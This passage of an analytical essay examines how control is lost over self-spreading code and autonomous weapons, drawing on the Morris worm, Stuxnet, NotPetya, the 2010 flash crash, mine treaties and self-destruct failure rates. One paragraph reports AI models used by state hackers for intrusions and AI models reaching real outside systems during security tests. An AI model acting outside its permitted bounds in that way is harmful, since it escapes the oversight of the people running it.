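On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which at the time linked about 60,000 computers. A worm is a program that runs by itself and sends working copies of itself to other machines. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, Morris wanted to show how weak the network's security was. He meant the worm to spread widely but use little computing time, so that nobody would notice it.

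Many copies on one machine would have slowed it down and given the worm away. Each new copy therefore checked whether another was already running, and if so, one of the two was supposed to quit. An administrator could have exploited this check by running a harmless program that posed as a worm, so Morris made some copies ignore the check. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* (1988), based on decompiled code, reports that one copy in seven skipped the check and became "immortal". The court gives a slightly different account, in which the worm copied itself onto an occupied machine every seventh time.

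A rough calculation shows why one in seven was far too many. Suppose the worm has already infected every machine it can reach, so every new copy lands on an infected machine. An immortal copy lasts until somebody restarts the computer. If it places more than seven copies before then, on average more than one of them will be immortal, and the number of immortal copies will grow. Computers at the time typically ran for a week or two between restarts. The worm tried to infect other machines on each pass through its main loop, which took about three minutes, so it made some 3,360 passes in a week. Even if only one pass in a hundred placed a copy, an immortal copy would place about 34 copies in a week, almost five of them immortal.

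The check also failed in ways that Morris had not intended. A copy that was due to quit kept guessing passwords for a while before it did. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found that the check often failed if several copies arrived within 5 to 20 seconds of each other, or if the machine was slow. Since extra copies slowed machines, each failure of the check made the next one more likely.

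Morris soon saw the worm multiplying much faster than he had expected. He and a friend at Harvard arranged an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, which went out at 3:34 the next morning. By then the worm had clogged the network, and some sites had shut down their mail or disconnected themselves, which blocked the instructions as well as the worm. The message took about 50 hours to reach Eichin and Rochlis's colleagues at MIT, and most sites had removed the worm by the time it arrived. The 50-hour figure comes from the time stamps Eichin and Rochlis reproduce, although they write of a 20-hour delay at one relay.

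Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, but GAO's *Internet Computer Virus* (1989) traces it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT, which somebody then applied to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. The worm destroyed no files, but it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000 in lost computing time and staff time. Morris had thus kept some control over what each copy did, but he lost control over the number of copies, which grew large enough to stop the machines from working.

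### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which a Belarusian antivirus company found in June 2010, sabotaged the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by the security company Symantec, reports about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, about 60% of them in Iran.

On nearly all of these computers Stuxnet did nothing except hide, spread and report back. It carried something like a target profile, and a very narrow one. According to Symantec, the code that changed motor speeds ran only if all of the following were true:

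- The computer could program industrial controllers made by Siemens.
- The controller was a particular model with a particular communications module.
- The controller was connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland.
- The motors were running at between 807 and 1,210 cycles per second, and had been for about 13 days.

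Stuxnet then drove the motors up to 1,410 cycles per second for 15 minutes. About four weeks later it slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up. There are no confirmed reports that it damaged machinery anywhere else, although the owners of the other infected computers still had to remove it.

A weapon with a narrow target profile can become useless if the target changes, and building it requires detailed knowledge of the target. An earlier version of Stuxnet attacked the valves that regulate gas pressure in the centrifuges. Langner, an industrial-security specialist who analysed the code, points out in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have made that version useless. The attackers needed to know the plant in great detail, and Langner concludes that they must have tested Stuxnet on working centrifuges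 filled with real uranium gas.

Stuxnet moved between computers on the same network or on USB sticks, and never tried random Internet addresses. Contractors who worked at Natanz carried it on their laptops to their other customers, some of which had private connections to offices abroad. Symantec traced 12,000 of the infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Many accounts, including one by the Center for Public Integrity, say that Stuxnet escaped from Natanz onto the Internet, usually after an engineer's laptop picked it up from an infected controller. Langner says a laptop could not have picked it up that way, because the controllers held only the sabotage code and not the part that spreads.

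If Langner is right, the attackers chose to let Stuxnet spread, so "escape" is the wrong word. Somebody had to carry the earlier version to the target. The attackers let the later version copy itself, probably because they had lost that access. It sent them the addresses of the computers it infected, so they could see how far it had gone. They gave up much of their control over where it went to reach a plant with no Internet connection, and relied on the profile to limit the damage.

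The attackers could not have called Stuxnet off. Langner found nothing in it that would let them switch off the code on an infected controller. In August 2010 Iran blocked the servers they had been using to send updates, and from then on Stuxnet ran without their involvement. It was set to stop infecting new computers after 24 June 2012, without needing any message from the attackers, but a controller that was already infected would have stayed infected until engineers reprogrammed it.

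### NotPetya

In June 2017 attackers hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update for accounting software that many firms used to file taxes in Ukraine. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files. Once inside a company, it used stolen passwords and flaws in Windows to spread through the internal network, which in a multinational could span the world. The Danish shipping company Maersk, which had an office in Ukraine, lost the use of computers at ports on several continents.

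*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) puts the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion across 65 countries. The figure is taken from another source, and nobody can add up every company's losses, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. NotPetya reached fewer countries than Stuxnet but did far more harm, because it had no profile restricting it to a particular kind of victim. Most of the first victims were Ukrainian because it started in Ukrainian tax software, but the program did not check which country a computer was in before spreading to it.

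| | What limited where it went | What limited what it did | Could its makers recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | A check for existing copies, which failed | It left files alone | They sent instructions, which arrived too late |
| Stuxnet | Local networks, USB sticks and a stop date | A profile that fitted very few installations | No |
| NotPetya | Very little after the first infections | Very little | No known way |

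### What carries over to munitions

A munition's search area limits where it goes, and its target profile limits what it attacks. Stuxnet suggests that a good profile can make up for a weak limit on location. For instance, an enemy could send the example munition false navigation signals, so that it searches a town while its position reading puts it over the desert. It will probably find nothing to attack there if its profile fits only one type of military radar, but it will find many targets if it looks for trucks. In both cases the limits have to be in the weapon at launch, because its operators may not know where it is.

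Testing a few copies of a program can fail to reveal how many copies will interact. The mail logs at Cornell suggest that Morris had been testing one of the worm's ways into other machines since 19 October. Such tests could show that a copy could get in, but not how thousands of copies would affect one another.

A group of munitions could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose each munition that dives on a radar announces this by radio, so that the others leave that radar alone. An enemy could protect its radars by imitating the announcement, so the designers make one munition in seven ignore it. In a test with two munitions, the chance of an unnecessary second strike is 1/7, or 14%. If twenty munitions reach the same site, the chance of at least one unnecessary strike is

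1 − (6/7)¹⁹ ≈ 95%

and it may come after the ambulances have arrived. Signing the announcements digitally would stop the forgeries without this side effect.

Recall fails for similar reasons. Morris sent his instructions over the network that the worm was clogging, and Iran cut the connection to Stuxnet's servers once it knew about them. Commanders are most likely to want to recall a munition when the enemy is jamming it or when their own channels are full of other urgent traffic.

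However, munitions do not copy themselves. An army that launches twenty can cause at most twenty strikes, and any still flying run out of fuel within hours. Stuxnet and the Morris worm had no such limits. A mistake with munitions is therefore easier to contain than one with a worm, as long as the army does not launch more before noticing the mistake.

The munitions' software does get copied, because the army installs the same update on every munition. NotPetya arrived inside an update from a legitimate supplier, and Stuxnet's drivers carried valid digital signatures made with certificates stolen from two companies. A munition that accepts any correctly signed update would accept software signed with a stolen certificate. Malicious code could also arrive through technicians' laptops, as the contractors at Natanz showed. An army can reduce the risk by updating a few munitions first and waiting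 to see how they behave, but the rest then keep any known weakness for longer, and a hidden instruction that waits for a certain date would still get through.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Programs that react to each other can also do things nobody intended, even if none of them spreads. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

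The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's summary of the findings, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Its designers presumably took high volume to mean there were plenty of buyers.

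That afternoon it was not. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about nine minutes, sold them aggressively for three, and then passed them back and forth among themselves. All of this counted as volume, so the program sold faster.

A simple model shows when such a loop runs away. Let *V* be the volume in one minute, *B* the trading that has nothing to do with the program, and *k* the number of times each contract it sells changes hands in the next minute, counting its own sale. Then

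*V*(next minute) = *B* + 0.09 · *k* · *V*(this minute)

If *k* is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times *B*, and if *k* is 10, it settles at ten times *B*. If *k* is above about 11, volume never settles, and the program sells faster every minute until it runs out of contracts. The firm chose the 9%, but *k* depended on other people's programs, which the firm could not inspect.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion. The regulators distinguish fast traders from "fundamental" ones, who buy or sell to change their holdings for longer. Mother Jones (2010) quotes their finding that fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net in that time, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000, fundamental buying and selling would have been roughly in balance, although other traders might have behaved differently if prices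 had not been falling.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. IFM (2011), a financial-industry institute, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through. Some sellers held back, more buyers came in, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. In slides for a joint meeting in May 2010, CFTC and SEC (2010) had already dated the start of the rebound to this pause.

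According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program that set off the fall kept selling after the pause, until 2:51, even as prices rose. The pause gave buyers a moment to look at the price and decide that it was too low. Since this happened only once, nobody can rule out that prices would have recovered anyway. The pause also covered only one market, and a second shortage of buyers, in individual shares, began at about the same time.

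The regulators did not attribute the crash to market manipulation. But in 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home near London, with trying to push prices down by placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed, but the case shows that an outsider can profit from knowing how other people's programs react.

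### Could weapons escalate in the same way?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of the 2012 American directive on autonomy, warned in his 2018 book *Army of None* of a "flash war", in which opposing autonomous systems react to each other and escalate before people can intervene. Armed forces automate because they fear being slower than the enemy. They keep their software secret, so neither side can test how its systems will behave against the other's. An error or a misread manoeuvre could then start fighting that neither government wanted, and no outside authority can pause a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

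The model of the crash helps to show why secrecy matters. Suppose side A answers every attack with *a* times as many weapons as it has just faced, and side B with *b* times as many. The exchange grows if *a* · *b* is more than 1 and dies out if it is less. If A cautiously sets *a* at 0.8 but B sets *b* at 1.5, the product is 1.2 and the exchange still grows. A's engineers know only *a*, so they cannot calculate the product in advance.

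In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon got into a loop over a textbook on the biology of flies. One always set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other always set its price at 0.998 times the first's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% per round, until the book cost more than $23 million.

Weapons, unlike prices, have to travel, which weakens the argument. If each side answers with loitering munitions from 20 km away at 100 km/h, each round of the exchange takes 12 minutes and ten rounds take two hours, which leaves time for a telephone call. With faster weapons at closer range, ten rounds of two seconds each would be over in 20 seconds, long before people could understand an unexpected event. Stocks of weapons also run out, whereas traders can pass the same contract around indefinitely.

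People also usually make decisions between engagements. Phalanx shoots at the incoming missile, not at the ship that launched it, so two ships that both carry it can't start a battle with each other through Phalanx alone. The example munition can attack only once. A flash war would require governments to give their machines standing permission to retaliate and enough weapons to keep doing so. It is easier to imagine a slower version in which one machine fires by mistake, the other side takes this for a deliberate attack, and people order the response. Human control doesn't stop the escalation in this case because the people deciding are wrong about what happened.

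Military systems have no common exchange. Few are as tightly connected as the E-mini market, where every order immediately affected everyone else's programs. But the exchange could pause all traders at once, while an army can put a circuit breaker only on its own weapons, for example by allowing two launches in ten minutes unless a commander approves more. An enemy who learns of this limit can trigger two launches with decoys and attack while the remaining weapons are held back. Such a limit is therefore more acceptable for weapons that retaliate than for those that defend a ship against missiles.

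Nobody has documented a flash war. In 2003, Patriot radars could together generate false missile tracks, which shows that military machines can cause errors in one another, but those radars were on the same side and nothing escalated. Scharre's argument is a good reason not to let weapons retaliate by themselves at short range. It is weaker as a prediction about autonomous weapons in general, because most of them can't respond to an attack.

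### Software that chooses its own targets

Attacks on computers don't have the travel time that slows an exchange of munitions. Nayak and colleagues define an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that selects its own targets from a set, and its own actions against them, without a human approving each engagement in real time. Stuxnet fits this definition even though it used no artificial intelligence, just as a naval mine fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

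Nayak and colleagues also try to measure human control over such systems. They score each from 0 to 1 on how well its user understands it (25% of the total), can predict it (25%) and can override it (30%), how much time there is to intervene (10%), and whether anyone can check its actions afterwards (10%). For Stuxnet this gives

0.25 · 0.60 + 0.25 · 0.55 + 0.30 · 0.29 + 0.10 · 0.35 + 0.10 · 0.30 ≈ 0.44

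They set the required score at 0.875 for a target that is 85% likely to be civilian. All eleven state operations they examined score well below that. The highest score, 0.66, is for Volt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers kept access to American infrastructure for at least five years.

They acknowledge that the weights and the threshold are illustrative, and the total hides a good deal. A system that scores only 0.60 on override and full marks on everything else would reach 0.88 and pass, which is why they also require a check of each part. Volt Typhoon is an odd case to include, because its hackers did much of the work by hand. The scores for Stuxnet are more useful one by one than as a total. Its makers understood it fairly well but could hardly override it, which agrees with Langner's analysis.

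AI has made it easier to automate the steps between choosing a victim and stealing its data. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so this was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed in 2026 that their AI models had entered real outside systems during security tests. In Anthropic's cases, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the Internet.

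Armed forces have long wanted operations that run at machine speed. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a day-long contest in which programs attacked and defended computers without human help. The winner, Mayhem, stopped producing attacks and repairs for part of the contest, and its developers couldn't tell why. The Center for Public Integrity later described Project IKE, an American system that estimates a cyber operation's chance of success as a percentage. The estimate's accuracy depends on the data behind it. Commanders could let an operation with good odds run without further decisions, though they were not yet doing so.

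In the 2026 conference paper *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly apply the idea of a flash war to computer networks. They consider fully autonomous warfare between AI systems a major risk but not a current capability. Much of their evidence comes from companies that sell security products, so their account of how fast attackers are automating calls for some caution. They describe a more concrete danger in automated defences. Some networks already cut off a suspicious section and undo changes automatically. If such a defence overreacts to something harmless, or an attacker deliberately triggers it, it may shut down the services it is supposed to protect.

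Their remedies include automatic circuit breakers and the separation of critical systems from other networks. Unlike a pause in a gun battle, these measures do not need the enemy's consent. Cutting off part of a network can still cause harm, for instance if a hospital depends on it. It may also fail, as it did for the sites that turned off their mail in 1988, because the worm had other ways in.

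## Stopping, recalling and expiring weapons

Stuxnet stopped on its preset date even though its makers could no longer reach it. Revoking a permission requires sending a message, but a permission with an expiry date can end without one, using only a clock.

Computer security uses both revocation and expiry. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed file with an expiry date. If a thief steals the site's private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate by publishing its serial number on a list. But someone who can intercept a visitor's traffic can usually block the list too. Many browsers accept a certificate when they can't reach the list, since a broken list server would otherwise make thousands of sites unreachable. Partly for this reason, the industry is cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days at the start of 2026 to 47 days from March 2029, which limits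 how long a stolen key is useful.

If a revocation message is lost, a permission that should have ended stays in force, whereas a lost renewal ends a permission that should have continued. An enemy who jams the example munition's link therefore blocks any abort command, but stops the munition if it needs regular renewals.

### Five ways to stop a munition

| Method | What it needs | How it fails |
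|---|---|---|
| Abort | A link, and an operator with enough time | Jamming, or a command that arrives too late |
| Recall | A link, a way to navigate, and fuel for the return flight | The munition crashes on the way, or lands with a live fuse |
| Renewable permission | A clock and regular messages | A lost message ends a good mission, or a forged one prolongs a bad one |
| Self-destruction | A clock and a working fuse | Damage or a faulty part leaves an unexploded warhead |
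| Self-deactivation | A part that runs down on time, such as a battery | The battery lasts too long, and the explosive remains in any case |

An abort calls off one attack, while a recall ends the mission. In the earlier example, the munition took five seconds to pull out of its dive. At 100 km/h it covers about 140 m in that time, so no command can stop the attack once the munition is closer than that to its target.

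American bombers used a form of renewable permission in the Cold War. Crews could take off on a warning and fly to a set point, but they had to turn back unless they received a coded order to go on, so they would come home if the radio failed. The same rule can be applied many times during a munition's flight. Each message from the operator then extends its permission to attack by, for example, six minutes.

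Each renewal needs a digital signature and a number that the operator never uses twice. Otherwise an enemy could record a renewal and broadcast it again later. Clock drift is less of a problem, because a cheap quartz clock that is off by 100 parts per million drifts by only 0.18 seconds in half an hour. But if the munition takes the time from satellite signals, an enemy who can forge those signals may be able to postpone the expiry.

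Expiry also limits how far a munition can stray. If it flies at speed *v* and lost contact *t* hours ago, it can be anywhere within a circle of area

*A* = π(*vt*)²

A munition travelling at 100 km/h that has been out of contact for 30 minutes could be anywhere within 50 km of where it lost contact, an area of about 7,850 km². If its permission expires after 6 minutes, it can travel at most 10 km before then, which reduces the area to about 314 km². The area is one twenty-fifth as large for a fifth of the time because it grows with the square of the distance travelled.

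These circles are the worst case, in which navigation has failed or somebody has tampered with the munition. A munition that works properly stays in its 50 km² search area, where the benefit of expiry is roughly proportional to the time it cuts. The camera version would pass 40 look-alikes in six minutes instead of 200 in half an hour. If the truck isn't there, the chance of a false match falls from 63% to 18%, which is still a considerable risk after the operator has lost contact.

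A shorter permission would reduce that risk but waste more munitions. Suppose the operator sends a renewal every minute and each one fails 20% of the time, independently of the others. A six-minute permission runs out only after six failures in a row, which happens in about 0.1% of half-hour missions. A two-minute permission would run out in about 64% of them. Under deliberate jamming, the failures are not independent, because a jammer that stays on for six minutes stops every munition in range. A commander can accept this for a weapon searching for a radar, but the same rule would be dangerous for Phalanx, because an enemy could switch off a ship's defence just before firing at it.

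Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) takes the words "deactivate or neutralize" from the Geneva draft. They could cover an abort button that works in seconds or a battery that runs out after months.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

Armed forces first faced these choices with mines, which the National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) describes as "capable of autonomously delaying or killing the enemy". The American naval officer Bagby distinguishes two kinds of sea mine in *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* (1925). A controlled mine is wired to the shore and can't explode until an observer there closes the circuit. A contact mine carries the whole circuit inside it, and any ship can set it off.

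Observers could use the wire in three ways. They could track a ship and fire when it was over the mine. They could wait for the mine to signal that a ship had touched it, and then decide whether to fire. Or they could leave the circuit closed, so that the mine exploded by itself, and open it only to let friendly ships pass. In the third case people supervised the mine without approving each attack. An enemy could cut the wire by dragging the seabed, but a mine that needed a current from the shore was then harmless.

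Contact mines were simpler to lay than controlled mines, but nobody could switch them off once they were laid. Early in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russia lost two ships to its own hastily laid contact mines, then delayed mining the entrance to Port Arthur until controlled mines arrived. Mines also did great damage to neutral merchant ships during and just after the war, and states responded with the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907).

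Article 1 of the 1907 treaty forbids unanchored contact mines unless they are designed to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. RAND's *The Drifting Menace* (2022) and a Chatham House briefing both count the hour from when the mine is released or laid, but the treaty counts it from when control ends. These moments are the same for a mine that a sailor pushes overboard, but they could be far apart for a munition with a radio link. The hour would then begin at the last contact, so the treaty's wording would work like a permission that each contact renews.

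An hour was a reasonable limit for a drifting mine. A two-knot current carries a mine 3.7 km in that time, so it stays within about 43 km². The example munition could be anywhere within about 31,400 km² after an hour, and its permission would have to expire after 2.2 minutes to keep it within 43 km². A treaty that set one time limit for all autonomous weapons would therefore be too loose for fast ones or needlessly strict for slow ones.

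The convention also required states to announce danger zones when they stopped watching anchored mines, and to do their utmost to remove their mines after the war. But states with older mines only had to convert them "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every state at war had joined. Bagby writes that navies laid about 204,500 mines in the First World War and generally disregarded the rules on drifting and loose mines unless compliance suited them. American drifting mines, however, had a valve that sank them after an hour. In *Mine Warfare and International Law* (1972), Levie concluded that both world wars had shown the 1907 rules to be insufficient.

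Pedrozo's *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict* (2024) explains that lawyers now consider these rules customary law, binding on everyone. That matters in the Black Sea because neither Russia nor Ukraine is a party to the convention, according to CIMSEC's *New Heights of Russian Hypocrisy and “Unlawfare” in the Black Sea*. Around the start of the war in 2022, some 400 anchored mines reportedly came adrift. Russia blamed bad weather, while Ukraine accused Russia of releasing them on purpose. Articles of War's *Damn the Torpedoes!* (2023) infers from later explosions that the mines had no suitable device to make them harmless. A mine that met the 1907 rules would have been harmless once adrift, whether it broke loose in a storm or was released on purpose. Articles of War's *Mine Clearance Operations in the Black Sea* (2023) reports that by the end of 2023 mines had killed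 or injured people along the coast and damaged several vessels, including a Romanian minesweeper.

### Failure limits for landmines

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), an agreement under the CCW, replaced the single word "harmless" with numbers. It applies them to anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance:

- At most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
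- Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, so that at most 1 in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days.

The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a part the mine can't work without, such as a battery. This is more dependable than self-destruction because a battery runs down without having to be triggered at the right moment.

If an army scatters 10,000 mines and all of them activate, the limits allow up to 1,000 to remain after one month and up to 10 to still work after four months. If self-destruction only just meets its limit, the back-up has to disable 99 of every 100 remaining mines. Up to 990 disabled mines would then lie on the ground with their explosive inside, and a farmer couldn't tell them from the 10 that still work.

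Both limits concern how a state designs and builds its mines, so a high failure rate in the field does not by itself prove a breach. They apply only to activated mines, not to those that failed to arm, which may still be dangerous. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need similar devices only "to the extent feasible", with no maximum failure rate. States could also delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they already had.

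Armies may use hand-laid anti-personnel mines without these devices inside a fenced, marked and monitored area. If enemy action forces an army out, it doesn't have to maintain these protections until it returns, and the force that takes the area must maintain them as far as it can. A stray munition on the enemy's side of the front would need a similar rule, since those who launched it can't reach it.

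### How the devices performed

American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, five years before the protocol. Crews set them to explode after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and the batteries were supposed to run down within 120 days. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) compares the results with the Pentagon's claim that self-destruction worked 99.99% of the time. At that rate about 12 mines should have failed, but a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported 1,977 failed mines there.

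The Department of Defense objected that the contractor had confused different kinds of ordnance. The contractor had reported 746 failed mines of one artillery-fired type, although American forces had fired only 432. This discrepancy is serious, but the count contradicts the claimed failure rate even without the artillery-fired mines. In a single sector, the contractor found 1,046 failed Gator mines, which is 0.9% of the 116,770 that aircraft dropped and about 90 times the claimed rate. Some of the department's experts suggested that the forces might have used many thousands more mines than they recorded, which would lower the percentage.

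All 1,977 failures together amount to 1.7% of the mines, well below the protocol's 10% limit on failures to self-destruct. The Army acknowledged in a manual that 2 to 5% of scattered mines fail to destroy themselves. Mines can therefore fail far more often than their owner says and still be legal.

The mines also remained unsafe to handle after their batteries died. Some of the contractor's staff said that what they took to be Gator mines had exploded untouched more than a year after the war, and they suspected the desert heat. The military attributed no American casualties to American mines, but it could not identify the cause of many of the explosions.

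The M85, an Israeli cluster bomblet, shows how two mechanisms can fail together. It should explode on impact, and a delay fuse should set it off if it doesn't. Makers and governments claimed that fewer than 1% failed to explode. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined sites that Israel had hit in southern Lebanon in 2006 and estimated that about 10% did. At the three sites with the best data, the rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. Many of the unexploded bomblets were damaged before they finished arming, for example as the shell ejected them, and neither mechanism could then work.

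Testers had missed this partly because they fired the bomblets at hard ground. Suppose the impact fuse works on 980 bomblets out of 1,000. That leaves only 20 to test the delay fuse, and even if all 20 explode, the testers have shown only that the delay fuse fails less than about 14% of the time. To measure a back-up properly, they have to disable the main mechanism first.

The M85 still left fewer unexploded bomblets than American types without self-destruction, although King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference the extra fuse explained. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), published as some European states considered leaving the treaty against cluster munitions, argues that no newer design changes the result, and that even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 unexploded bomblets in southern Lebanon. The organisation campaigns against these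 weapons, but it is right that the number left unexploded depends on how many are used as well as on the failure rate. If an army launches twenty loitering munitions and 10% fail to destroy themselves, it has to find two warheads.

Old self-destructing mines are still in use. Ukrainian forces appear to have scattered some around Izium in 2022. These mines were designed to explode within 40 hours, but the mechanism often fails, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Banned Landmines Harm Civilians* (2023).

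Timothy Connolly, a former Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch that many officers had privately said they would never use scattered mines where their own troops were operating, even mines designed to destroy themselves soon afterwards. When states negotiated the ban on anti-personnel mines, the United States wanted an exception for self-destructing mines. According to an interview in Meduza's *Pulling at the fine fabric of international humanitarian law* (2024), the other states refused, partly because it would have looked bad if only rich countries could keep their mines.

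### After a failure

Security teams that find an intruder in a company's network usually contain the damage, preserve the records, find the cause and fix every machine with the same weakness. An army can do the same after a mistaken strike, although each task is harder with weapons.

An army can't wait to find the cause of a wrong attack before it suspends launches. Suppose a munition hits the wrong lorry, and the army keeps launching ten more an hour with the same software. If each has a 5% chance of attacking the wrong target and suspending launches takes six hours, the army should expect three more wrong strikes. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down their second friendly aircraft eleven days after the first. Clearing unexploded weapons is also dangerous. Seven American engineers died clearing bomblets from an Iraqi airfield in the Gulf War, and the Pentagon blamed poor training.

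Preserving records conflicts with self-destruction, because the explosion also destroys the munition's log. The munition could send a short report whenever it receives a renewal, but jamming might block the most important report, the one from the last minute. The army can at least keep a record of what it knows without a link, such as the software version, the target profile, the search area and the time of each renewal. Amended Protocol II requires similar records for mines, with copies kept at a level of command high enough to keep them safe.

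GAO found that many such records from the Gulf War had disappeared or contradicted each other, and the Army wasn't sure whether it had laid two minefields. The Pentagon never explained the unexploded mines in Kuwait. Its experts suggested possible causes including faults, misuse, higher failure rates than expected and unrecorded use, each of which would need a different remedy.

The American military has sometimes responded well to defects in its stock of weapons. When tests showed that one type of mine did not destroy itself at the chosen time, it suspended the mine's use during the investigation and warned soldiers not to approach armed ones. In another case, the Army suspended only the production lot that had failed a test, which it could do because it knew which mines belonged to that lot. The protocol now requires a serial or lot number on new mines. For an autonomous munition, the software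 version matters at least as much, since one faulty update can affect every lot.

Like any revocation, a suspension order may not reach a unit that has lost contact with headquarters. The army can also give each target profile an expiry date, perhaps a month ahead, so that a unit that misses the order can use a faulty profile for a month at most. But a surrounded unit might then lose the use of good weapons when it most needs them.

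An army can correct its other munitions after a wrong strike but can't undo the deaths, whereas a company that revokes a stolen password too late can often cancel the payments and restore its files from a backup. An army therefore has more reason than a company to investigate errors that did no harm. For example, an operator who aborts a munition's dive at an airport radar has found the same fault in the target profile that a wrong strike would have revealed, and the munition can still return with its log.

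## Control over the technology: suppliers, exports and late regulation

An army can suspend a faulty munition within hours, but restricting a whole kind of weapon is harder because factories, suppliers and foreign armies may already rely on it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they find out, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

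Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume they will make mistakes, since he did not expect better forecasts to solve this problem. He recommended choosing options that let them discover a mistake quickly and correct it cheaply, which means watching for trouble, keeping alternatives available and avoiding commitments that take decades to produce benefits.

Reversibility usually costs something. Suppose it adds *e* to the price, the chance of having to reverse the decision is *p*, and reversal costs *C* without the precaution and *c* with it. The precaution pays on average if

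*e* < *p* · (*C* − *c*)

For example, an army buying 100,000 drones might pay $50 each, or $5 million in all, to make their targeting software replaceable. If the software proves dangerous, replacing it would cost $10 million, while scrapping drones whose software can't be replaced would cost $100 million. The extra $5 million is worth spending if the chance of this happening is above 5.6%. Nobody knows that chance at the start, but it is easier to judge whether it exceeds such a low threshold than to estimate it exactly.

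### Autonomous drones since 2013

In 2013, when Article 36 first asked for meaningful human control, nobody knew how well software would recognise vehicles. Image recognition had improved sharply only the year before. People mostly pictured future autonomous weapons as advanced aircraft, and few expected Ukraine and Russia each to build more than a million cheap drones a year. It was also not obvious that jamming would give armies a strong reason to let drones finish an attack on their own.

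However, states already knew a good deal about such weapons. Harpy, which seeks out radars, had been in use since the 1990s, and a British doctrine note had described letting a drone fire based on its own sensor data as a small technical step. States could have agreed then to keep such weapons from targeting people. Ignorance is therefore a weaker explanation for the lack of any rule than for the lack of detailed rules on cheap drones.

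Drones are easy to replace. If an army uses up 10% of its stock every week, less than half of today's drones are left after seven weeks and about 6% after six months. A ministry that changed the software on the production line could therefore change nearly the whole fleet within a year, whereas a fighter aircraft may serve for thirty years. The spread of recognition software, cheap computers and people who know how to combine them is much harder to reverse. Jamming also puts any army that unilaterally gives up onboard targeting at a disadvantage. Collingridge counted competition among the things that make a technology inflexible, and here each side's jamming gives the other a reason to make its drones more autonomous.

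### Losing control through dependence

Langdon Winner questioned the dilemma's assumption that people would change course if they learned of the harm in time. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. A large technical system needs certain conditions to keep working, and the people who depend on it provide them. They may be unable to do without the system even if they know exactly what is wrong with it.

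An army that lets software steer its drones over the last kilometre to the target needs fewer skilled pilots. After some years it trains fewer, and those it has get less practice. If the government then requires a human to steer every drone to its target, the army may be unable to comply. Following Collingridge's advice to keep alternatives available would mean training pilots the army doesn't strictly need, which is hard to justify in a wartime budget.

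The computer illustrates Winner's other point, that a technology's origins explain little about its effects. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* notes that military needs shaped the computer, but hippies and nonconformists also took it up. Civilian technology also finds military uses. Russian drones contain small computers from Nvidia, which made its name with chips for video games. Controlling the original designers would not have prevented either kind of use.

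### Encryption in the 1990s

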